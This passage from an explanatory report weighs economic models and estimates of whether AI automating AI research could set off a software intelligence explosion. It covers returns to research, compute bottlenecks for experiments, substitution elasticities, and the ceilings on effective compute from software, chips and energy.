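| Training gains for language models that do not depend on scale, 2012–23 | 1.09-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the first estimate half the weight because it measures the cost of running AI, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. The others get a sixth each. None of his draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

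The lowest estimate is especially relevant when chips are fixed. Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They found that changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, while everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. If chips stopped increasing, training runs would eventually stop growing, and these scale-dependent changes would contribute less to progress.

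Software progress would probably not stop on fixed hardware, since researchers could still look for algorithms that work well at the largest scale they had already reached. Davidson and Houlden lower r by only about 43% to account for fixed hardware, whereas removing all the scale-dependent gains would lower the growth rate by almost 90%.

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Tadepalli measures it by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have more than doubled each year since late 2022. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would put efficiency returns above 4. Counting compute for experiments as research effort would instead lower the returns to 0.8.

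Another mismatch is that three of the four efficiency estimates cover roughly the decade before the hiring boom, while the growth rate for research effort is recent. If effort grew more slowly in that decade, dividing those estimates by the recent rate understates the returns to research effort.

Tadepalli's definition of efficiency may lead to another underestimate. In his model, an AI that does a task better than any human counts as more efficient, but his data mostly track the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They may therefore miss much of the value of superhuman judgement about which research to pursue. Davidson and Houlden try to count such gains with a factor of two for capability. Applying that factor here would raise efficiency returns to about 2.1, although some of the gain might already be counted under capability.

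Other estimates are also close to the threshold of 1. Tadepalli lists 0.83 for computer chess and 1.26 for image recognition. For language models, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, the only range on his list that lies wholly above 1. A software explosion on fixed chips looks about as likely as not, and small changes in how people measure efficiency can move the central estimate across the threshold.

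### Why the number of chips still matters

In Tadepalli's model, as in the simpler equation earlier, the number of chips affects how fast the loop runs but not whether it eventually accelerates.

Davidson and Houlden imagine a company with 10^21 FLOP per second to run AI researchers. If each AI needs 10^15 FLOP per second to work at human speed, the company can do the work of a million people. That is just enough to replace each of 1,000 employees with 30 copies running at 30 times human speed.

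A company with a tenth of those chips could run only three copies per employee at that speed. In Davidson and Houlden's simple formula, the initial speed-up would fall from 15 times to about 8, before accounting for fewer experiments, and every later doubling would take about twice as long. A developer that starts with a hardware overhang would get a larger initial speed-up, because its first fully automated research team would already be very large.

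Fixed hardware also limits how far the loop can go, because no algorithm can get unlimited work out of a given chip. In Davidson and Houlden's model, if r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 and progress starts to slow after software has covered only a sixth of the distance to its ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude. The real slowdown could begin earlier or later.

Even at the software ceiling, ten times as many chips, or chips ten times as fast, would provide ten times as much effective compute.

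## Whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop software progress

AI systems that do research need chips both to think and to test their ideas. Tadepalli's model leaves out the experiments that test these ideas, although they use a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments, including any training that did not directly shape a released model.

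Suppose 1,000 human researchers share a company's experiment chips equally, and a million AI researchers replace them. Each AI would have a thousandth of a person's share, so an experiment that used to take a day would take almost three years. The AIs could take turns with the chips instead, but most would be waiting at any given time.

An early blog post, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, informally raised this objection, arguing that large numbers of virtual researchers could not test all the ideas they came up with. Developers could get more out of each experiment for a while. But in Forethought's account of the sceptic's case, each improvement takes more experiments than the last, so progress slows once developers can no longer make experiments more efficient.

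### How easily labour can replace experiments

The objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. A high σ means that extra thinking can easily make up for missing experiments.

The earlier formula for laboratory equipment and labour works here too:

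research input = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

K is now compute for experiments, γ is its weight, and ρ is (σ−1)/σ. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose labour rises 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed, and each has a weight of 0.5. With σ = 0.7, the exponent on labour is about −0.43, so the labour term shrinks to 0.05. The research input is then (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05)^(−2.33), or 4.5 times its starting level. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

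| Increase in labour | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 4.5-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |
| 1-million-fold | 5.0-fold | 1,000-fold | 250,000-fold |
| Unlimited | 5.0-fold | No limit | No limit |

The value of σ starts to matter a great deal only after labour has increased tenfold. The estimate of 0.7 comes from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval. Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Forethought quotes, argued that an elasticity this low would end a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold, but said they knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

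### A first estimate for AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one. They start from the semi-endogenous equation and put the formula above in place of research labour. AI can do everything a human researcher does, so better software increases L, but the chips for experiments stay fixed. In the notation of the earlier sections, software progress explodes under these conditions:

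| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |
| σ = 1 | r(1 − γ) > 1 |
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |

If σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, so progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find (β below zero). Human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ equals 1, the condition is the same as the earlier one for chip research, with compute in place of equipment. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually substitute for compute, and the condition is the usual one for software returns.

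To estimate σ, they collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, so σ can be estimated from how much companies increased their compute per researcher. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and companies use ten times as much per researcher, σ is 1. If they use a hundred times as much, σ is 2. The estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes and remove most of the objection.

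Whitfill and Wu then measured research compute in frontier-sized experiments, because experiments may have to grow with the largest models to reveal anything useful about them. They divided each company's research compute by the compute in its training runs to get the number of these experiments it could run. If a dollar buys twice as much computation as before but training runs have grown tenfold, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much.

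Measured this way, the cost of experiments rose faster than the cost of researchers, yet companies did not replace experiments with researchers. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a company needs researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, so a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

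The companies made the same purchases in both versions, but in one they bought more compute because it was cheap, and in the other because they needed ever larger experiments.

| Data and method | σ for compute | σ for frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
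| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test. This overstates the similarity, because the σ estimate of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and the others in its column are above it, although 0.89 is too imprecise to distinguish from 1. The threshold may also matter little in practice, since with equal weights a σ of 0.89 rules out infinite growth but still lets research become about 300 times as fast.

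The paper acknowledges that its data are weak. It assumes that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate at the start of this section suggests nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, though the definitions may differ. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the result only if the true ratio changed over time. The frontier version is especially sensitive to such changes, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes.

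There is also a reason to distrust the estimate of 2.58. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it completely changed the conclusion. The elasticity therefore depends on whether small experiments can guide the development of large models, an engineering question that these data can't settle.

### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

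Tom Davidson's Forethought paper on compute bottlenecks argues that small experiments can often replace large ones. AI researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. If an experiment using a thousandth of the compute of a full-size run were informative enough, a company could run 1,000 of them in place of one full-size run.

Critics doubt that the most valuable ideas show up at small scale. Josephson (2025) examined this question with a team at the University of Chicago in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI. Josephson reports that the improvements most helpful to large models are roughly those that take the most compute to find and check.

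*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the danger with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, a company with fixed chips gains nothing from them, however brilliant its AI researchers are.

The same paper also suggests how software progress could continue despite a shortage of compute. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because companies kept giving them bigger runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academics already do to some extent. Past discoveries can't show how many such algorithms exist, because few well-funded researchers had a reason to look for them.

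Davidson also argues from history. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it did not. Research staff grew quickly in the same years, which might have hidden a mild bottleneck. But if σ were close to zero, extra staff could not have made up for the drop in experiments, so this argument counts against the lowest estimates of σ.

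AI researchers could also choose their experiments better, design them more carefully, catch errors beforehand and stop unpromising runs early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Economists' estimates of σ miss this effect because they account for extra workers but not cleverer ones.

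There is waste to remove. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, each 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. METR gave six AI models the same task, starting from an already highly optimised record, with budgets of up to $10,000.

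The agents found some improvements cheaply, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. More searching by these agents was therefore a poor substitute for human judgement, though later models may judge better. The sceptic can also accept that choosing experiments better would bring a large one-off gain, because once every experiment is well chosen, progress again depends on how many experiments the chips can run.

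Davidson's strongest reply is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can test twice as many models of a given ability. The supply of experiments would therefore grow along with the AI workforce, rather than stay fixed as the objection assumes. If both grew in proportion to software efficiency, σ would drop out of the conditions above, and an r above 1 would be enough for an explosion.

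Better algorithms ease a shortage of compute for experiments only if the experiments don't have to grow with frontier training runs. Whitfill and Wu point out that such algorithms improve experiments and frontier training runs equally, so the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run stays the same. A company could respond by holding its best model at one level of ability for a while and reducing the compute it needs. The company could then run many more AI researchers and later use them to build a more capable model. How far this would go depends on whether lessons from the more efficient models still apply to the more capable one.

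### How far to trust the elasticity

The economists' estimates that Forethought collects imply a maximum speed-up from unlimited labour of between 2-fold and 100-fold. Many of them come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two. A software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula behind these limits over that range. Studies of longer periods also tend to find an elasticity of substitution (σ) closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganise their work to use whatever they have in abundance. Fast-thinking AIs might be able to reorganise their work in only days or weeks.

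Davidson thinks it implausible that the maximum speed-up is below tenfold, since a trillion superintelligent researchers could surely improve on the way people run experiments today. He puts σ between 0.83 and 1. At the lower end, 1,000 times as much labour would make research about 10 times as fast, compared with 32 times at σ = 1. In this range, a shortage of compute would slow an explosion but not prevent its early stages. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware.

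Epoch AI's researchers also worry about extrapolation, but think it could just as well make the forecasts predict progress that is too fast. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries have to come before others.

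They also show that a shortage of compute can still hold back software progress when σ = 1. AI companies spend roughly two-thirds of their research money on compute. If γ is therefore set to 2/3, the condition r(1 − γ) > 1 requires an r above 3. Their central estimate of r for language models is 1.89, which makes r(1 − γ) only 0.63.

Davidson and Houlden lowered r by only a quarter when they assumed that compute for experiments stops growing. If they had lowered it by two-thirds, their final value of 1.2 would have been about 0.5, too low for progress to accelerate. The size of this reduction may matter more than whether σ is slightly above or below 1.

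Ho and Whitfill would rather settle such questions by experiment, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. The main difficulty is cost, because checking whether a discovery works at the frontier means paying for a frontier training run.

Until someone does this, a bottleneck seems more likely to arrive late than to prevent any speed-up. A σ near zero fits poorly with a decade of steady algorithmic progress. But acceleration could continue indefinitely on a fixed supply of experiments only if σ were at least 1, and the evidence for that comes mainly from the version of the estimate that doesn't account for the growing size of models.

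### Is the feedback strong enough now?

It is possible to test the feedback without knowing σ. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, ask how much one generation of AI speeds up the research behind the next. Progress accelerates by itself if

returns to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of software efficiency > 1.

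They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From past data, they estimate that the returns to research are 1 and the last term is about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

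The paper considers even a fourfold speedup very likely an overestimate, and that figure measures how fast people work, not how fast research advances. If labour is a third of research and σ is 1, quadrupling labour raises research input by only 59%, or 3% per point.

However, the average could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19%. The paper expects the effect to keep growing and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In METR (2026), a short note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration a loose first draft and say the evidence for bottlenecks is not overwhelming.

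Other measurements of the speed-up vary widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures collected by Cunningham and his co-authors. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The amount of code written is a poor measure of research progress, because an engineer can write eight times as much and still wait just as long for a training run.

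Anthropic also compared its models with people at choosing what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This result is more relevant to the compute shortage because better choices reduce the number of experiments needed, but it does not show how much compute they saved.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. Those AIs use chips that could otherwise run experiments. The company evidently thinks this use is worthwhile, but with a fixed stock of chips, running more coding AIs would leave less compute for testing their ideas.

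### What a limit on chips would change

Better chips relieve the shortage, so a hardware ceiling matters more when labour is a poor substitute for experiments. The next table again uses 1,000 times as much labour and equal weights, but compute for experiments also grows.

| Compute for experiments | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.5-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |
| 10 times as much | 37-fold | 100-fold | 303-fold |
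| 100 times as much | 241-fold | 316-fold | 433-fold |

Today's kind of chip may have room for roughly a hundredfold gain in efficiency. That gain multiplies research input by more than 50 if σ is 0.7, but adds only about 60% if σ is 2.

A limit on chips' energy efficiency would make little difference to a software explosion that was over within a year. At recent rates, chips become only about 1.4 times as energy-efficient in a year, whether they could eventually improve 200-fold or a millionfold. The limit would matter much more afterwards, or in a slower takeoff, when researchers had used up the gains from better experiments and were waiting for more compute.

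The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If energy efficiency improved 1.4-fold a year, the remaining 2.4-fold came from running more chips on more power. Compute for experiments could therefore keep growing quickly after chips reached their efficiency limit, as long as factories and power supplies kept expanding at that pace.

If σ is below 1 and AI labour is abundant, software's steady growth rate can be no higher than r times the growth rate of experiment compute. If r is 1 and a constant share of chips goes to experiments, this limit would slow software progress from 3.3-fold to 2.4-fold a year. If the supply of chips and power then stopped growing, software would still improve, but more slowly each year.

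## How far effective compute could grow before progress levels off

The equations behind those growth rates put no limit on software improvement, but real software has one. Davidson and Houlden point out that no software will ever make a basic calculator perform as well as a top expert. Forethought estimates how far each feedback loop could go before reaching such limits, ignoring regulation and other human obstacles.

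Its central estimates are 13 OOMs from better software, 6 from better chips (the Landauer headroom derived earlier) and 5 from building more chips with energy captured on Earth. Capturing all of the Sun's energy in space would add another 9. Effective compute could grow by 13 OOMs from software alone, 19 with better chips, and 24 with more chips using energy captured on Earth, or 33 using all of the Sun's energy.

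### How much better software could become

Forethought starts by comparing AI training with human learning. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, 30 years of learning take about 10^24 FLOP. In February 2025, Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, which would put it as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2. If GPT-6's operations were as useful as the brain's, AI training would need 100,000 times as much computation as human learning, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

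The brain is probably well short of the limit too. Forethought adds 4 to 12 OOMs for improvements beyond the brain, which brings the total to between 9 and 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13. GATE's default software ceiling of 4 or 5 OOMs would only let AI roughly match human learning.

Davidson and Houlden later listed the possible improvements on human learning one by one.

| Improvement | Possible gain |
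|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the brain | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Only data relevant to the job | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3- to 10-fold |
| A better learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
| Faster communication than language allows | 3- to 10-fold |

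Multiplying all the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because they may have counted some gains twice.

The top row accounts for 4 of the 10 orders of magnitude between the low and high totals. It comes from a rule of thumb that language models learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if each second counts as one. By that rule, a smaller network trained on far more data could perform as well as the brain with much less computation. But nobody knows whether a synapse is like a parameter, or a second of experience like a fragment of text.

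The figure of 10^24 FLOP also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began. The human genome holds at most about 10^9 bits, so evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge compared with what a large AI model stores. But it may have passed on a very good learning algorithm, which could be short and still extremely hard to find.

### What the 2026 models imply

GPT-6 now exists, and training it seems to have taken far less computation than the 10^29 operations Forethought assumed. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for GPT-6 Astra, about a hundredth of that. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used even less, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

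The table shows how the software estimate changes with the training run used as the starting point.

| Starting point | Training compute (FLOP) | Gap to human learning (OOMs) | Further room beyond the brain (OOMs) | Total (OOMs) | Midpoint (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's assumed GPT-6 | 10^29 | 5 | 4 to 12 | 9 to 17 | 13 |
| Davidson and Houlden's first fully automated researcher | 10^28 | 4 (range 2 to 6) | 4 to 10 | 6 to 16 | 11 |
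| GPT-6 Astra | About 10^27 | 3 | 4 to 12 | 7 to 15 | 11 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.7 | 4 to 12 | 6.7 to 14.7 | 10.7 |

The last two rows are illustrations, because the comparison is meant to start from an AI that works as well as a person. If Astra doesn't work that well, an AI that does would take more than 10^27 FLOP with Astra's software, and the gap would be larger than 3 OOMs.

A run of 10^29 FLOP may be some years away. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the hundredfold increase from Astra would take almost three years. But about a third of past growth came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI says an end to that trend could slow growth after 2027. Without that third, the increase would take a little over four years. If developers reach human-level AI sooner through better software, they will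 have used some of the headroom before AI takes over the research.

These OOMs describe how much more ability developers could get from the same training run. Software that is 13 OOMs better would make a run of 10^29 FLOP as good as one of 10^42 FLOP with the original software. The OOMs don't measure how far the compute needed to train a human-level AI could fall, and Davidson and Houlden think the limit on that reduction could be much closer. Starting from 10^29 FLOP, a 13-OOM reduction would let someone train a human-level AI with 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 performs in about ten seconds. A 17-OOM reduction would cut that to a thousandth of a second.

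### How many more chips the world could power

Forethought uses energy to estimate how far chip production could grow. At the time of its note, data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI used 10% to 20% of that, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the total. Forethought supposes that AI's share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these give a 300,000-fold increase, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which it rounds down to 5.

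The 9 OOMs for space are easier to check. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so capturing all of it would provide roughly a billion times more energy than solar power on Earth could.

Heat might stop expansion on Earth sooner. GATE limits the energy used for computing to 1% of what Earth radiates, and Forethought's figure would be several times that limit. However, most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway, so solar power adds less heat than the same amount of nuclear power. Forethought also counts only energy, but expansion on this scale would require enormous numbers of factories too.

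At recent rates, using up even the Earth-based headroom would take more than a decade. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the figure used earlier, with more power contributing a factor of about 2.4. At 2.4-fold growth a year, 5 OOMs would take 13 years.

More recent data suggest slower growth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity settled at that rate, the same 5 OOMs would take 20 years.

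### Software is the largest uncertainty

The next table combines Forethought's software range with two limits for chips. The low column uses 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of improvement, the limit for today's kind of chip, and the other columns use 6.

| Sources of progress | Low (OOMs) | Forethought's central figure (OOMs) | High (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Software and chip technology | 11 | 19 | 23 |
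| The same, with more chips on Earth | 16 | 24 | 28 |
| The same, with all of the Sun's energy | 25 | 33 | 37 |

Software improvements could raise effective compute by 9 to 17 OOMs, a range wider than the distance from today's chips to the Landauer limit. The high estimate, with no improvement in chips, exceeds the 15 OOMs that the low estimate and perfect conventional chips would give together. Knowing exactly where chip efficiency will level off would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about effective compute.

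The central software figure has also fallen. It was 13 OOMs in February 2025. A month later, Davidson and colleagues used about 12 for most of their calculations, which lowered the combined totals to 18, 23 and 32. The midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's range, published that August, is 11. These changes are small compared with the width of the range, and Davidson and Houlden urge particular caution about the software limit they assume.

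### Whether the gains can be added

Adding OOMs assumes that a tenfold gain in software is worth the same however many chips there are. That is roughly true for small changes, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) warns against relying on it over many OOMs. Computation and algorithms complement each other in training, so a huge gain in one may achieve little without a gain in the other.

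Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains in training efficiency came from changes that help more as training runs grow. If that pattern continues, some of the 13 OOMs of software progress will be impossible on a fixed stock of chips, so the figure for software alone is too high. Adding chips would make those gains possible.

Some gains may also be counted twice, as both software and hardware improvements. Davidson and Houlden's allowance for the brain's physical constraints includes the slow speed of its signals. Faster signals come at least partly from better hardware, so they should not count as purely a software gain.

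Chips using energy from space would struggle to train a single model together if they were spread around the Sun, because light takes over 16 minutes to cross Earth's orbit. They could still run separate AIs, so most of those 9 OOMs would probably go toward more AIs, which is less useful than a more capable one if the work is hard to divide.

### Whether effective compute still tracks ability

Davidson and colleagues translate orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute into ability using the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which each took about 3 OOMs. On that scale, software could provide about four more such steps and chip technology another two. The researchers say this holds if the recent relationship between effective compute and ability continues, but the evidence for that relationship comes from only a few steps so far.

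Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that doubling the computation in a person's lifetime learning would be worth about 30 IQ points. Thirteen orders of magnitude are about 43 doublings, so the same rule would add about 1,300 points. IQ is a measure of how someone ranks among other people, so a score that far above everyone else's has no clear meaning.

Whether progress looks fast can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly linearly on the standard scale. That scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

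He makes a similar point about reliability. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute halves an AI's error rate, which starts at 10%. After 13 OOMs, the AI makes about 8,000 times fewer errors and can work 8,000 times as long between them. Its success rate rises from 90% to 99.999%. The improvement would matter enormously for a job with thousands of steps but add little to a single answer that was already usually right.

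The link between effective compute and ability is probably strongest for work that developers can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would be enough where nobody can clearly rate the answers. A gain of 13 OOMs could therefore make an AI far better than people in some fields but not obviously better in others.

### How growth would end

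Ord represents the slowdown by subtracting a damping term from the growth equation:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K.

Here f(A) is how fast A would grow with no ceiling, and K is a large constant. The second term is negligible at first, but it grows faster than the first and cancels it when f(A) reaches K. Ord also gives a more general version, f(A) − g(A), where g can be any function that starts near zero and eventually catches up with f. The slowdown might come from a shortage of further improvements or from the growing size and complexity of the system. In the second case, progress could stop well before the AI was as good as possible.

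How progress slows matters as much for software as it did for chips. The table below compares Ord's equation with Davidson and Houlden's assumption that the returns to research fall by equal steps. This illustration uses Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, which make f(A) proportional to A^1.05, and puts the ceiling 13 OOMs away in both cases.

| How progress slows | Progress accelerates for | Peak growth rate relative to the start |
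|---|---|---|
| Ord's damping term | The first 11.7 OOMs | 3.7 times |
| Returns fall by equal steps | The first 2.2 OOMs | 1.14 times |

The two forecasts have the same starting returns and the same ceiling, but in one, progress accelerates almost to the end, while in the other, the acceleration is barely noticeable and ends early. The two would be hard to distinguish using early measurements. Ord argues more generally that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the equation.

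He expects an explosion to go through several phases. Human research first produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over, each trip around the feedback loop gets shorter and growth speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth enters the steady exponential phase described earlier, then levels off as A nears its ceiling. The steady phase assumes that each trip improves A by a fixed percentage. If each trip added a fixed amount instead, A would grow linearly.

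Ord also lists several kinds of ceiling, any of which might stop progress. The last column of the table relates them to Forethought's totals.

| Ceiling | Why progress might stop there | Effect on the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict some chaotic systems | Effective compute could keep growing, but with little benefit |
| Resources | The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it is slow | The 33-OOM total already includes this limit |
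| Kind of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far from the limits of physics | Chips add 2 OOMs instead of 6 |
| Kind of algorithm | The best neural network may be far from the best possible software | Part of the software headroom is out of reach |
| Training data | Much knowledge is unrecorded or hard to put into words | Software loses up to 8.5 OOMs |
| The starting AI | It may be unable to find the next improvement | Progress could stop at any level |

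The figure for data combines the top three rows of Davidson and Houlden's list, before they lowered the total for double counting. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a brain would learn most efficiently from about 10,000 times as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, or roughly 300,000 years of experience. AI could generate much of this data for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the results. Data about how new materials behave or how people react to a policy would have to come from the real world and would arrive much more slowly.

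### A large explosion can still be slow

The ceilings limit how far effective compute can grow, and the time it takes to reach them depends on how quickly it doubles. The next table shows how long it would take to reach each of Forethought's totals at three steady growth rates.

| Total growth | Doublings | One doubling a day | One doubling a month | One doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 OOMs | 43 | 6 weeks | 3.6 years | 43 years |
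| 19 OOMs | 63 | 9 weeks | 5.3 years | 63 years |
| 24 OOMs | 80 | 11 weeks | 6.6 years | 80 years |
| 33 OOMs | 110 | 16 weeks | 9.1 years | 110 years |

The theoretical speed limit mentioned earlier is one doubling a day, about 100 times the recent pace. For chip production, Davidson and colleagues point to fruit flies, which take a week to grow from egg to adult and can lay up to 100 eggs a day. A fly population, brains included, can grow about a hundredfold in eight days. This proves that physical things can copy themselves quickly, but a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and nothing like a chip factory has ever reproduced itself.

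A high ceiling on effective compute gives a feedback loop more time to accelerate. But it can't make the loop accelerate if the returns to research are too low, or shorten the time it takes to make a wafer or build a factory.

The loops can also reach their limits at different times. Suppose software improves by 3 OOMs in six months and then stops. Better and more numerous chips would keep raising effective compute, but at the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, the next 3 OOMs would take almost six years. If chips then reached their efficiency limit, building more of them would still increase effective compute. Davidson and colleagues expect the later loops to revive software progress too, because new chip designs and larger stocks of chips make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile.

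They also describe two scenarios without such an obvious pause. In one, neither software nor chip research can sustain acceleration, so a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. It speeds up and eventually reaches doubling times of a few months or less, because its limits are so distant. In the other, software improves by 6 OOMs or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in chip production. The slower loops then take over before anyone notices software levelling off.

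### Growth within a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that, without a software feedback loop, the largest training runs will grow 10,000-fold in the decade from 2025 before power and other limits stop their growth, and algorithms will become 1,000 times as efficient. Effective training compute would then rise 10-million-fold over the decade, or about fivefold a year, which is slower than its recent growth of more than tenfold a year.

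With a software feedback loop, they expect effective compute to grow by roughly 12 OOMs, though the figures in their table add up to 13, with 9 from better algorithms and 4 from more training compute. They also expect a 10,000-fold increase in the compute available for running AIs. Multiplying everything together, they get 11 OOMs of growth in AI research effort without the loop and 16 or 17 with it.

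Under the faster forecast, algorithmic progress could reach its limit by the end of the decade. Nine OOMs of better algorithms would use up all the possible gains at the low end of Forethought's range, and the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range is only 6 OOMs. At Forethought's midpoint of 13 OOMs, 4 would remain after the decade ended.

Much less growth might be enough to transform technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take about a 600-fold increase in total research effort, or just under 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows by 7 OOMs in the decade after AI matches human researchers, even though training runs stop growing. In their model, this increase produces more than 300 years of progress.

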